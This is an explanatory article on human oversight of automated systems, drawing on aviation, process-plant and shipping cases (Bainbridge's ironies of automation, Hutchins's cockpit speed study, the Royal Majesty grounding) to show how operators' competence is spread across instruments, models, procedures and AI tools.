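# Human oversight of automated systems when the operator's competence is spread across tools

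## What a human overseer is asked to do

Human oversight of an automated system means watching a machine do a job, noticing when it goes wrong and stepping in. Airline pilots do this while the autopilot flies, as do control-room staff in chemical plants and power stations, drivers using steering assistance, and radiologists reading scans that software has marked up. Programmers and office workers now do it with AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. All of these people are *operators*, meaning that they run or supervise an automated system and must take over when it fails.

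Designers and lawmakers count on the operator as a safeguard. Whether this works depends on what the operator knows and can do when the system fails, and much of what operators know is outside their heads, in instruments, predictive models, written procedures and AI assistants.

### From controller to supervisor

An operator without automation reads a gauge, moves a valve and reads the gauge again. Once a computer does the reading and the moving, the operator's job becomes supervisory control, as described in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. The human sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer, which controls the process through its own sensors and motors. The term comes from the office, where a supervisor gives general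 directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the report's simplest example, a lift operator sees a passenger about to step in and presses "door open" to reverse the automatic closing. A nuclear plant has the same structure, but with so much more machinery between the person and the process that no supervisor can be aware of everything happening in it.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation (1989), the first reliable autopilot began to turn the pilot from a controller of the aircraft into a manager of systems who watches displays for deviations. Wiener and Curry (1980), in the NASA study *Flight-Deck Automation*, cite benefits of automation such as fuel savings and the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is flying towards terrain. Crashes into terrain fell dramatically after the US Congress made the system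 mandatory in 1974, although pilots complained about its false alarms.

### The chain of tasks

Sheridan and Hennessy describe a cycle in which supervisors plan the work, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary and learn from the result. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists diagnosis as a separate function. When something fails, the steps that matter are, in order, monitoring the system, noticing the problem, diagnosing it, taking over and correcting it. Supervision can fail at any of these steps, and the incidents that Wiener and Curry collected show several ways this happens.

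In December 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011 was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The captain and first officer took the lamp apart to check the bulb and had trouble getting it back together. Meanwhile the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft was sinking in a slow spiral. The instruments showed the descent, an altitude chime sounded, and a radar operator who saw the altitude falling asked the crew an ambiguous question. The crew never noticed the descent, and the aircraft hit the ground.

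Another crew, leaving Los Angeles in a Nord 262, did react. A safety device had turned the blades of the right propeller edge-on to the air, as it should after an engine failure, but the engine had not lost power. A broken hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism had triggered the device. The crew then shut down the left engine, the one still driving the aircraft, and the flight ended in a fatal ditching in the Pacific. This crew failed at a later step, either in working out which engine was still driving the aircraft or in acting on that knowledge. In a milder incident, the pilots saw at once that their aircraft, which was steering itself, had turned the wrong way over a checkpoint, but it swung through more than 45 degrees before anyone acted.

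Operators also have to judge whether warnings are real. A DC-9 was accelerating for take-off at Denver when the control column began to shake, the signal for an imminent stall. Airspeed and pitch looked normal, but the crew abandoned the take-off, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. The only fault was in the alarm. Both pilots had met false stall warnings before, but Wiener and Curry think they probably had little choice but to treat this one as real.

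### Handover, situation awareness and being out of the loop

*Handover* is the transfer of control from the automated system to a person. It lasts from the first sign that the person is needed until they have stable control. Suppose a car is steering itself along a motorway and sounds a chime because there are roadworks ahead. The driver puts down a phone, looks up, takes the wheel, weaves a little and settles into the lane. The handover starts with the chime and ends when the driver is steady in the lane, not when their hands first touch the wheel.

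How much the driver knows at the start depends partly on what the system requires. *Do you trust me?*, a study of drivers' responses to automated evasive manoeuvres, explains that partial automation requires the driver to watch the road and be ready at all times. Conditional automation lets the driver stop watching, but the driver must respond when the car requests it.

In the second case, the driver has to rebuild *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what matters in the current situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A driver who sees a ball roll into the street has perceived what matters, but also needs to realise that a child is probably behind it and expect the child to run out.

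An operator is *out of the loop* when they have not been controlling the system and so have lost track of its state. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, connect this with complacency and fading vigilance. When the automation does something unexpected, the operator may struggle to understand it or to take back manual control. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of partially automated cars, defines the term more narrowly as a temporary disengagement from both controlling and monitoring. By that definition, a pilot who is not controlling the aircraft but watches it closely is still in the loop. It is doubtful, though, that watching is enough. Wiener and Curry asked in 1980 whether people need a "warmup" when they switch from monitoring to controlling, and experimenters have since studied the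 delay in simulators.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper by a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of why the supervisor's job is so hard. Most of its examples come from process plants, with some from the flight deck.

1. The designer regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so automates everything that can be automated.
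2. The operator keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection of tasks, together with the duty to monitor the machine and take over from it.
3. Takeover comes when something is wrong with the process, which usually calls for unusual actions. At that moment the operator needs more skill than average, and a lighter load.
4. Skill of this kind comes from running the process by hand, and the automation has taken that practice away.

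So the designer has left the person a job that only somebody in continuous control could do well.

Bainbridge's argument depends largely on what she counts as skill, part of which is manual. When an experienced process operator changes a plant's output level, the output reaches its target smoothly after a few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and makes the output oscillate. Fine timing is the first thing to fade without practice, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a novice after taking over, and then be unable to tell whether the swings on the display come from the fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

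Overseers need long-term knowledge of how the process behaves so that they can invent a response to something unfamiliar. They can retrieve this knowledge easily only if they use it often. They build it by acting and seeing what happens, and they do not retain classroom teaching without practice.

An overseer also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant's state. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who comes in to respond to an alarm doesn't have time to do this and must make decisions with minimal information.

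Monitoring is harder than it looks. Vigilance studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. The usual remedy is an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write a log does not help much, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them if the plant's owner installed it because it decides better and faster than a person. The operator can at best judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is not obvious on what grounds.

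The paper draws on existing studies and plant experience, and does not measure how fast skill fades. Three years earlier, Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had cited lost flying skill as a contributing factor. But they had reports from instructors of perceptible skill loss among co-pilots from highly automated wide-body jets, and one airline had doubled en-route training time for such co-pilots when they moved to the older Boeing 707. Many pilots regularly switched the autopilot off to keep up their skills.

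Bainbridge also allowed for exceptions. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine can do it automatically. Operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice. Automation can also help operators think. In one study that Bainbridge cites, pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft itself reported planning more with the autopilot on, presumably because it freed them to think. The argument applies most strongly to systems that rarely fail and cannot simply stop, such as an airliner in flight. Bainbridge therefore ended the discussion of training by suggesting that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training its operators.

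The operators Bainbridge wrote about in 1983 had previously done the job by hand. She worried that automated plants depended on those skills and that later generations of operators would lack them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the same concern about AI agents, warning that people who learn a task with an agent's help may never acquire the knowledge they need to take over. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), knowledge workers are also moving from producing content to checking what an AI has produced, which puts them in roughly the same position as the process operator, checking output produced faster than they could have produced it themselves.

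### When oversight counts as effective

For a long time "human oversight" had no agreed meaning. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines oversight of an AI system as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using that system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Technology may support them, and the work may be spread over an organisation. For example, a radiologist corrects one report while a safety officer watches for a slow decline in the software's accuracy. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

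Oversight can pass that test in three increasingly demanding ways:

- **Handover.** A person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This takes enough situation awareness to make the transfer safe.
- **Error detection.** The person spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it. Success depends on whether the errors are detectable at all, whether this person can detect them, and whether the available interventions work.
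- **Synergy.** The person steps in on wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone, to the point where human and machine together do better than either would separately. Oversight must then also limit the harm that people do by intervening when they should not.

The order makes sense as a ranking of how much judgement each task requires, though in a fast-moving vehicle a handover may be the hardest task of all. Handover is also harder than it looks on paper, where it is easy to assume that the system will signal when it is in trouble. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data-protection watchdog, lists this assumption as flawed. Systems often cannot assess their own limits, and a system that does register high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing control to a person. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect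 a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. When a system misses a hazard in this way, it does not alert the operator, who has to detect the error before any handover can begin.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set four conditions that a person must meet for oversight to be effective, and Gaube and colleagues build on them. The overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not provide. *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of what the system is doing, what the risks are, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. *Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter who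 must both hire the best candidates and ensure that the hiring software is fair may find that the two aims conflict.

Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility consists of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and that an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. Combined with Bainbridge's work, this account implies that if overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, even a conscientious overseer lacks the relevant kind of self-control, and the fault lies with whoever designed the job.

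The conditions also seem to affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less connected to its crash, and less knowledgeable, than those who had a choice. Their actual knowledge may have been no worse, but an overseer who feels ignorant is presumably slower to step in.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions. They hold that a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, so competence is closely tied to the conditions already listed, and an overseer without it is unlikely to meet them. By contrast, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, notes that the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

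Some of what an overseer knows may depend on tools, although everything above places the knowledge in a person. A plant operator may know the level in a sealed tank only because a gauge shows it, and what the level will be in ten minutes only because a model predicts it. The gauge and the model are *tools*, meaning things outside the operator's head that supply knowledge for the task. The ability to run the plant is then a *distributed competence*, which belongs to the operator and the tools together and to neither alone. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge for the purpose, not perfect knowledge, and the operator has enough while the gauge is accurate. Bainbridge had already identified the problem of operators who become highly practised at using computer displays and then lose those displays in an emergency. Gaube and colleagues ask anyone who sets up an oversight scheme to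 write down how the overseer's own technology can fail. What counts as sufficient knowledge and the power to intervene when the knowledge belongs to a person and tools together, and one of the tools is wrong or unavailable?

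## How an operator's competence is spread over instruments, models and procedures

We can't know what remains when a tool fails unless we know what the tool contributed, and people rarely ask this while the work is going well. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins worked it out for one small job that airline crews do on every flight, finding the right landing speeds and keeping track of them. Hutchins is a cognitive scientist and pilot who had observed crews on more than 100 airline flights. The study concerns the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet.

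### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

An airliner's wing is normally shaped for fast flight. To fly slowly before landing, the crew extend slats from the front edge and flaps from the back, which enlarge the wing and give it more lift. Each setting has a minimum speed that leaves a safe margin above the stall, where the wing can no longer hold the aircraft up. Fast air strains the flaps, so the crew can't extend everything early and have to match each setting to the speed fairly closely. They also need a speed for the landing itself, and all of these speeds depend on the aircraft's weight.

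The crew prepare the speeds 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they still have time. A display on the fuel panel continuously computes the weight, say 121,600 pounds, so nobody has to add up fuel and load. One pilot flies. The other, who handles the radio, systems and checklists, takes out a booklet with a card for each weight, usually in steps of 2,000 pounds, and opens it at 122,000. The card lists 227 knots as the minimum with slats and flaps in, 177 with the slats out, and so on down to 128 for landing with full flaps. The pilots don't need to know how speed varies with weight, because the card for the right weight also lists the right speeds.

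Next, the pilot reads the speeds aloud, and both pilots slide small markers called speed bugs around the rims of their own airspeed dials, to 227, 177, 152 and 128. Copying the speeds takes some short-term memory, and the most common mistake is probably swapping two digits. Once the bugs are in place, the pilots can forget the numbers. When the needle nears a bug, the pilot flying calls for the next setting. This pilot still has to know which setting each bug stands for, because the dial does not show it.

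On the final approach, an orange pointer inside the dial marks the target speed, and the pilot who is not flying must call out any deviation of more than five knots. The base of the pointer is about ten knots wide, so if the needle touches any part of it, the speed is close enough and the pilot doesn't have to subtract. Engineers at Boeing, whose dials have a similar pointer, chose that width to make the pointer easy to find without hiding more than one large tick mark. Pilots discovered for themselves that they could also use it to judge deviations. The pilot flying hears "five knots fast" and doesn't have to look at the dial.

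Speed bugs let pilots judge whether a needle is near a marker, which is easier than remembering and comparing numbers. Hutchins rejects the usual description of them as a memory aid, because they leave the pilots' own memory unchanged. He attributes memory of the speeds to the cockpit as a whole. Studying thought this way, as something that arises between people and the things they work with, is called *distributed cognition*. *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (Hutchins, 2013) describes it as a perspective on all cognition, which no experiment could prove or disprove. It therefore cannot show that a given division of labour is safe, but it is useful for oversight because it shows where the knowledge is, and so what would be lost with each tool.

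In the cockpit study, Hutchins never saw a crew fail to set the speeds, and he did not test how crews would manage without the cards or bugs. Crews may well remember more than they need to, because they read, hear and repeat the numbers, but nobody can tell from watching them how long those memories last.

### Five places where competence can sit

Knowledge of the landing speeds is partly in the pilots' memory and skill, and partly in instruments, predictive models, written procedures and colleagues. In most supervised systems, knowledge is spread across the same five places, and each has its own ways of failing.

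The advantage of memory and skill is that the operator always has them available. But another task can easily make the operator forget a number, and skill fades without practice, as Bainbridge argued. Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, studied pilots who fly more than one type of aircraft and found that a sequence of movements learned in one cockpit can be wrongly triggered in another. They think Hutchins's account leaves out too much of this bodily knowledge.

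Instruments show the present state of the system, but their readings are only as reliable as their sensors. An airspeed dial depends on probes that sample the air outside. OPSGROUP, an aviation information service, reports that obstructed probes accounted for 44 of 55 cases of unreliable airspeed on Airbus aircraft. In a few cases, somebody had left on the covers that keep dirt out. The Points Guy, a travel site, recounts that when ice briefly blocked the probes of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic in 2009, the crew faced conflicting displays, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the ocean.

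A predictive model supplies something that no instrument can measure yet, such as the speed at which a loaded aircraft can take off. Its result can be wrong even when its calculation is correct, because someone entered a wrong number. According to SKYbrary's *FMS Data Input Errors*, the airline association IATA found 309 safety reports from 2007 to 2011 in which crews had entered wrong data into flight management computers. A fifth of the reports concerned performance data and the rest navigation data. The worst accident of this kind destroyed a cargo Boeing 747 on take-off at Halifax in 2004 and killed its crew. NASA teaching material about an aircraft whose tail struck the runway after a wrong weight entry describes a partial safeguard. The crew get their take-off speeds from one computer, and a second computer calculates less refined speeds from a weight that they enter separately.

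Procedures store decisions that somebody made earlier, with time to think. The rule about extending flaps close to the minimum speed settles a trade-off between stalling and straining the flaps, and a pilot can follow it without knowing about the trade-off. The pilot needs the reason only in a situation that the rule's writers did not foresee. A procedure can also become a ritual. Before landing, both pilots must compare their speed bugs with each other's and with the card, and then say "set and cross-checked", but they can easily say this without looking.

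Competence can be spread across a team so that no single person needs to be able to do the whole job. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* summarises Hutchins's earlier fieldwork on a navy ship, where a team of about five plotted the ship's position every few minutes when it was near land. Two people each sighted a landmark and phoned in its direction, a third wrote the directions down, and a fourth drew both lines on the chart to see where they crossed. Each step was simple, but a dead telephone line would stop the whole calculation, and nothing would show that a number had been misheard. If colleagues read from the same wrong card, their agreement makes the team more confident but gives it no new information.

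### Checking displays against the world and against one another

Psychologists distinguish two ways of getting a judgement right. *Correspondence* means the judgement fits the facts. A pilot seeks correspondence by weighing fallible cues from the world, such as how the runway looks or how dark a cloud is. *Coherence* means the pieces of information fit together. A pilot seeks coherence by checking that displays, settings and flight modes agree with one another and with what should be happening at that stage of the flight.

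Early pilots relied on correspondence. Airmail pilots followed railway tracks, and their aircraft had one landing light angled downwards so that they could follow the tracks at night. In cloud, the senses can badly mislead a pilot about which way is up, so manufacturers added an artificial horizon, and later weather radar and navigation computers. These instruments are usually more accurate than the eye, and they work in fog. But a pilot in fog can't compare the altimeter with the ground, and can only check whether the altimeter, the navigation display and the autopilot settings make sense together. Pilots in an electronic cockpit therefore reach correct judgments about the world mostly through coherence, provided that the instruments are accurate.

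The crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in 1992 seem to have wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same setting, "–33", meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft hit a mountain. The two settings look much alike, and experience in judging runways by eye does not help a crew tell them apart, so they have to read the numbers and modes and reason about them. Such reasoning is usually exact but occasionally wildly wrong, whereas judgements by eye tend to be slightly off. It also takes time, and in one experiment, pilots who had to diagnose a problem quickly overlooked relevant information and were less accurate.

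Coherence among the displays is not enough, because they can all indicate a perfect approach to a runway blocked by a stalled lorry. When the systems themselves fail, the crew may have only correspondence to rely on, as the pilots of a United Airlines DC-10 did when it lost all its hydraulics in 1989. Pilots therefore need both abilities, though a career in electronic cockpits presumably gives them much more practice at coherence than at correspondence.

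### What AI adds in remote operations

A remote operator who supervises harbour cranes from a distant control room has no window onto them, depends on sensors, screens and a network, and cannot smell smoke or hear a motor straining. In *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025) consider what happens when AI is added to this arrangement. They reason from imagined situations in highly automated ports, without new data, so their paper is best read as a list of things to look out for.

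Unlike a speed card, an AI system may take actions as well as provide information. When bad weather makes several ships arrive together, it may change docking times and reroute ships on its own, and operators who can't see why may override it with only a partial understanding. The paper proposes that the AI negotiate its plan with the operators beforehand instead of explaining it afterwards.

AI also changes what information the system as a whole retains. On the MD-80, the crew reset the speed bugs for each approach, but a speed card stays valid for the life of the aircraft because the relation between weight and speed does not change. A port's AI may hold years of records without separating lasting information from temporary information, and may keep favouring a crane that used to be reliable despite its recent wear. Jacobsen and colleagues want operators to be able to inspect and correct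 these records, and perhaps to receive suggestions about what the system should discard.

The most interesting proposal is that AI could serve as the fallback when the network fails, reversing the usual arrangement in which a person backs up the machine. A system that waits for its supervisors would leave ships queuing outside the port, and one that sticks to its schedule would not adjust to worsening weather. An AI with some authority could reorder the queue until the connection returned. But the operator must eventually take back control without having seen what happened during the outage. The AI would have to log its decisions and mark the uncertain ones, and for a while the operator's competence would depend largely on that log.

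### Whether unaided performance is a fair test

*Unaided performance* is how well a person does a task without a named tool. Suppose an examiner takes away a pilot's speed cards and asks for the landing speeds at 122,000 pounds, and the pilot gets several wrong. The pilot's unaided performance on this task is poor, but that does not show that the pilot is bad at the job. A pilot writing for AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, recalls that the displays in a new Boeing put an end to learning so many figures by heart, and sees no point in memorising what is available at a glance.

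Philosophers have argued over a general version of this question since Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, proposed that some tools are literally part of the mind. Their principle is that a process outside the head is thinking if we would call it thinking when it happened inside. In the computer game Tetris, turning a falling shape in the imagination takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. The paper's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address of a museum, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought of it. The notebook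 qualifies as part of his mind because he uses it constantly, can consult it easily and automatically accepts what it contains. If speed cards qualify too, an examiner who removes them is testing a pilot without part of the pilot's mind.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, agrees that thinking depends heavily on outside props but denies that this makes them part of the thinker. Fully understanding Germany's invasion of Poland requires knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Rupert sees no reason to give up this more modest view if it explains the same findings. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, call the step from "connected to a thinker" to "part of the thinker" a fallacy. Nerves are connected to muscles without being part of them, and a pencil does not think just because a mathematician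 is holding it. They want a criterion for what counts as cognitive, and suggest that it must involve states whose meaning, unlike a fuel gauge's, does not depend on convention. They concede that psychology has no established theory of this. On their view, the card is equipment and not part of the pilot, so the examiner is testing the whole pilot.

Some educators favour assessing people with their tools. In *Distributed learning*, Heersmink and Knight (2018) work out what extended minds would mean for teaching and assessment. In *Distributed Learning and Isolated Testing*, Fawns and O'Shea (2018) call for assessments in which students use technologies and networks to show that they can work as part of a larger system. For everyday operation this seems right, because an exam without cards would reward a pilot who has memorised the tables over one who notices that the booklet is open at the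 wrong page.

The philosophical dispute matters less for takeover than one might expect, because both sides accept that performance drops when the tool is lost. Clark and Chalmers also count a tool as part of the mind only if it is generally available when needed, but a fallback operator has to be ready for the times when it isn't. They also require the user to accept the tool's information automatically, as Otto does with his notebook. This conflicts with oversight, because an operator who accepts a gauge's readings without question has stopped monitoring it, and so the more closely a tool fits their description, the harder it is for its user to notice that it has gone wrong.

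A fair test therefore removes the tools that could plausibly fail on the job, along with whatever would fail with them, and leaves the rest. It is reasonable to ask a pilot to fly without a working airspeed dial, but rather pointless to ask for the speed tables from memory when the operating manual has a second copy. Clark would probably not object. According to New Scientist, he regards handing mental work to devices as neither good nor bad in itself, but worries about how vulnerable people become if generative AI and other online services are suddenly unavailable.

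### A missing tool or a changed person

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) distinguishes a person who merely lacks a useful tool from a person whom the tool has changed. A plant operator might predict tank levels correctly 90% of the time with a model and 60% of the time without it. The 30-point drop measures what the model contributes, not whether using it has harmed the operator's own skill. Testing for harm requires a comparison with similar operators who never had the model. If they also score 60%, the first operator is only missing a tool, and a spare would solve the problem. If they score 75%, working with the model has lowered the operator's unaided score by 15 points, and a spare would only hide that loss. If they score 50%, the operator has learned something from the model.

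Comparing the operator's scores before and after using the tool would not isolate its effect, because people also change with time and practice without it. A single score can also mislead. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues discuss medical trainees who had received advice from a biased AI. When the trainees later worked alone, they did slightly better on the kind of case the AI had got right, but repeated its systematic error on others. In a second diagnostic study, trainees' later unaided accuracy depended on how the AI support had worked, particularly on whether they got feedback after each case. But accuracy alone could not show whether they had become better at telling cases apart or just more inclined to give one of the answers.

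The other two cases concern whether the benefits of an AI tool last after people stop using it. School pupils with an AI tutor did much better in practice sessions, but there was no detectable difference in a later exam taken without it, so most of their advantage seems to have depended on having the tool. By contrast, a personalised conversation with an AI corrected people's misconceptions about psychology, and they still did better than a comparison group two months later. None of these people were supervising machinery, but the studies do show that good performance with a tool is a poor guide to what its user can do afterwards.

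### An inventory for landing an MD-80

Anyone who relies on a human to take over from an automated system can list the judgements the job requires, where each one comes from, and what remains if that source fails. For a crew landing an MD-80 on instruments, the list might begin as follows. The sources given for the speeds are from Hutchins, and most of the fallbacks are inferences that an airline would need to test in a simulator.

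| Judgement | Source | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| How heavy is the aircraft? | Weight display on the fuel panel | The loaded weight from the departure papers, minus an estimate of the fuel burned |
| Which speeds suit this weight? | Speed card | Tables in the operating manual, then a sense of what is normal |
| How fast is the aircraft flying? | Airspeed dial | The other pilot's dial, unless it has the same fault; otherwise nose angle and engine thrust |
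| When should the next slat or flap setting go out? | Speed bugs, and knowing what each one stands for | Comparing numbers on the card and the dial, at a busy time |
| Have the slats moved? | Light on the instrument panel | The handle, which shows only what the crew selected, and any change in how the aircraft flies |
| Is the speed within five knots of the target? | Orange pointer and the other pilot's calls | Subtracting from a remembered landing speed |
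| Is the descent path right? | Instrument landing display | The view of the runway, if there is one; otherwise abandoning the approach |
| Is the runway clear? | The pilots' eyes | The controller's word, or abandoning the landing |

Some fallbacks demand much more of a crew than others. A crew that loses the speed card needs a minute with the manual, but one that loses both airspeed dials must immediately rely on a flying skill it may not have used for years.

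The list also assumes that the crew will know when a source is missing. If they open the booklet at the wrong weight, no source is missing, but the card, the bugs and the pilots' calls will all be wrong in the same way. The best clue is the weight display a few inches above the card, but someone has to think to compare the two.

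## Detecting a malfunction with tools that may share its cause

If both pilots set their speed bugs from the same wrong speed card, comparing the bugs won't reveal the error, but the weight display can. Detecting a malfunction usually means combining several imperfect pieces of evidence, and an extra piece is useful only if it can be right when the others are wrong. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, quantifies this.

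### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose a reviewer checks software changes, a few of which contain a serious error. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound changes that the reviewer flags as well. A high hit rate proves little by itself, since a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%. *Sensitivity*, written d' ("d-prime"), takes both rates into account:

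d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645, so a reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound changes has a d' of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. Guessing gives a d' of 0. If the same reviewer becomes more suspicious and wrongly flags 20% of the sound changes, the hit rate rises to 79%, but d' is still 1.645 because the reviewer is no better at telling faulty work from sound.

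Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, apply this measure to reviewers helped by an automated checker. They use the standard rule that the squared sensitivities of independent sources of evidence add up. Independent random errors partly cancel, as they do when repeated measurements are averaged, so two equally good sources together have twice the d'² of one, and about 1.4 times the d'.

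In the example, people without special training have a d'² of 0.25 from what elementary tests would show them. Trained skill adds 2.46 and the checker adds 6.25. With all three, d'² is 8.96 and d' is 2.99, which gives 91.1% detection at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The other combinations are calculated the same way.

| Evidence available | d'² | d' | Errors detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
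| Baseline only | 0.25 | 0.50 | 12.6% |
| Baseline and trained skill | 2.71 | 1.65 | 50.0% |
| Baseline and checker | 6.50 | 2.55 | 81.7% |
| All three | 8.96 | 2.99 | 91.1% |

Gan and Gan chose these inputs for illustration, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. With these inputs, trained skill is worth about 9 percentage points when the checker works and 37 when it doesn't, so everyday results give an organisation little reason to maintain that skill.

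### What a shared cause does to the sum

The squares add up only if the sources err independently. Take two equally sensitive sources and add their readings together. A fault shifts the total by 2d'. If the random errors in the two readings are unrelated, the total has a variance of 2. If the errors have a correlation of r, the variance is 2 + 2r, because errors that point the same way no longer cancel. Dividing the squared shift by the variance gives:

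combined d'² = 4d'² / (2 + 2r) = 2d'² / (1 + r)

A source with a d' of 1.645 catches 50% of faults at a 5% false-alarm rate. Two independent sources of this quality catch about 75%. If their correlation is 0.5, they catch 60%, and at 0.8 they catch 54%. At a correlation of 1, the second source duplicates the first, and detection falls back to 50%. Most of the benefit of a second source is therefore lost well before the two become identical. As early as 1985, Sorkin and Woods analysed the case of a person and an automated monitor watching partly correlated channels.

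The formula describes sources whose random errors overlap. The problem is worse when the malfunction is in something the sources share. Suppose the level gauge on a sealed tank sticks at 60%, and a model uses the gauge's reading to predict the level in ten minutes. Ten minutes later, the operator sees that the prediction roughly matches the gauge and is reassured. But both numbers come from the stuck reading, so the error cancels out when the operator compares them. To find the fault, the operator needs *independent evidence* (evidence that does not depend on the sensor, data or model that may have failed), such as the level visible in a glass tube on the side of the tank.

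An indicator can also depend on the command sent to a device rather than on what the device does. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor system for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the valve's control mechanism had power, so it went out when the system commanded the valve to close, whether or not the valve actually closed. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which was independent evidence of a leak, but the operators attributed the heat to a slight leak that the valve had before the accident.

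### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995. The following night, in clear weather, it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the accident, reconstructs how several checks could agree for a day and a half while the ship drifted off course.

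About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which works out a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. It chirped for one second and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The installer had not connected the external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark, because they expected a failed GPS to send blank or frozen positions.

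To guard against bad position data, the autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning position and would sound a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But both calculations now used the same gyrocompass and speed log, so they produced practically the same position while wind and sea carried the ship west-southwest, and the alarm did not sound.

Most of the officers' own checks also relied on the GPS. Every hour they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, using GPS coordinates. The master repeatedly came to the bridge and compared the chart with the electronic map on the radar screen, which also took its position from the GPS, and the two agreed. According to the NTSB, the plotting "in no way verified the validity of the GPS data".

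The ship carried an independent source, a Loran-C receiver, which finds a position from radio stations on land. It showed the correct position when the ship grounded. Two officers testified that they had compared it with the GPS during the voyage, and the chief officer remembered a difference of about one mile at 17:00 and again at 18:00. Those readings are hard to reconcile with a GPS error of at least 15 miles by 22:25, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been cross-checking deliberately. The second officer, who had the last watch, regarded Loran-C as a backup for when the GPS failed, so he would have looked at it only after learning of the failure some other way.

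The crew had evidence from outside the ship all evening. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 15 miles away. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, but he told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy. From about 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were probably on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes normally can't see. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He also told the master that he had seen the next buoy when he hadn't, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A few minutes before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, again without result.

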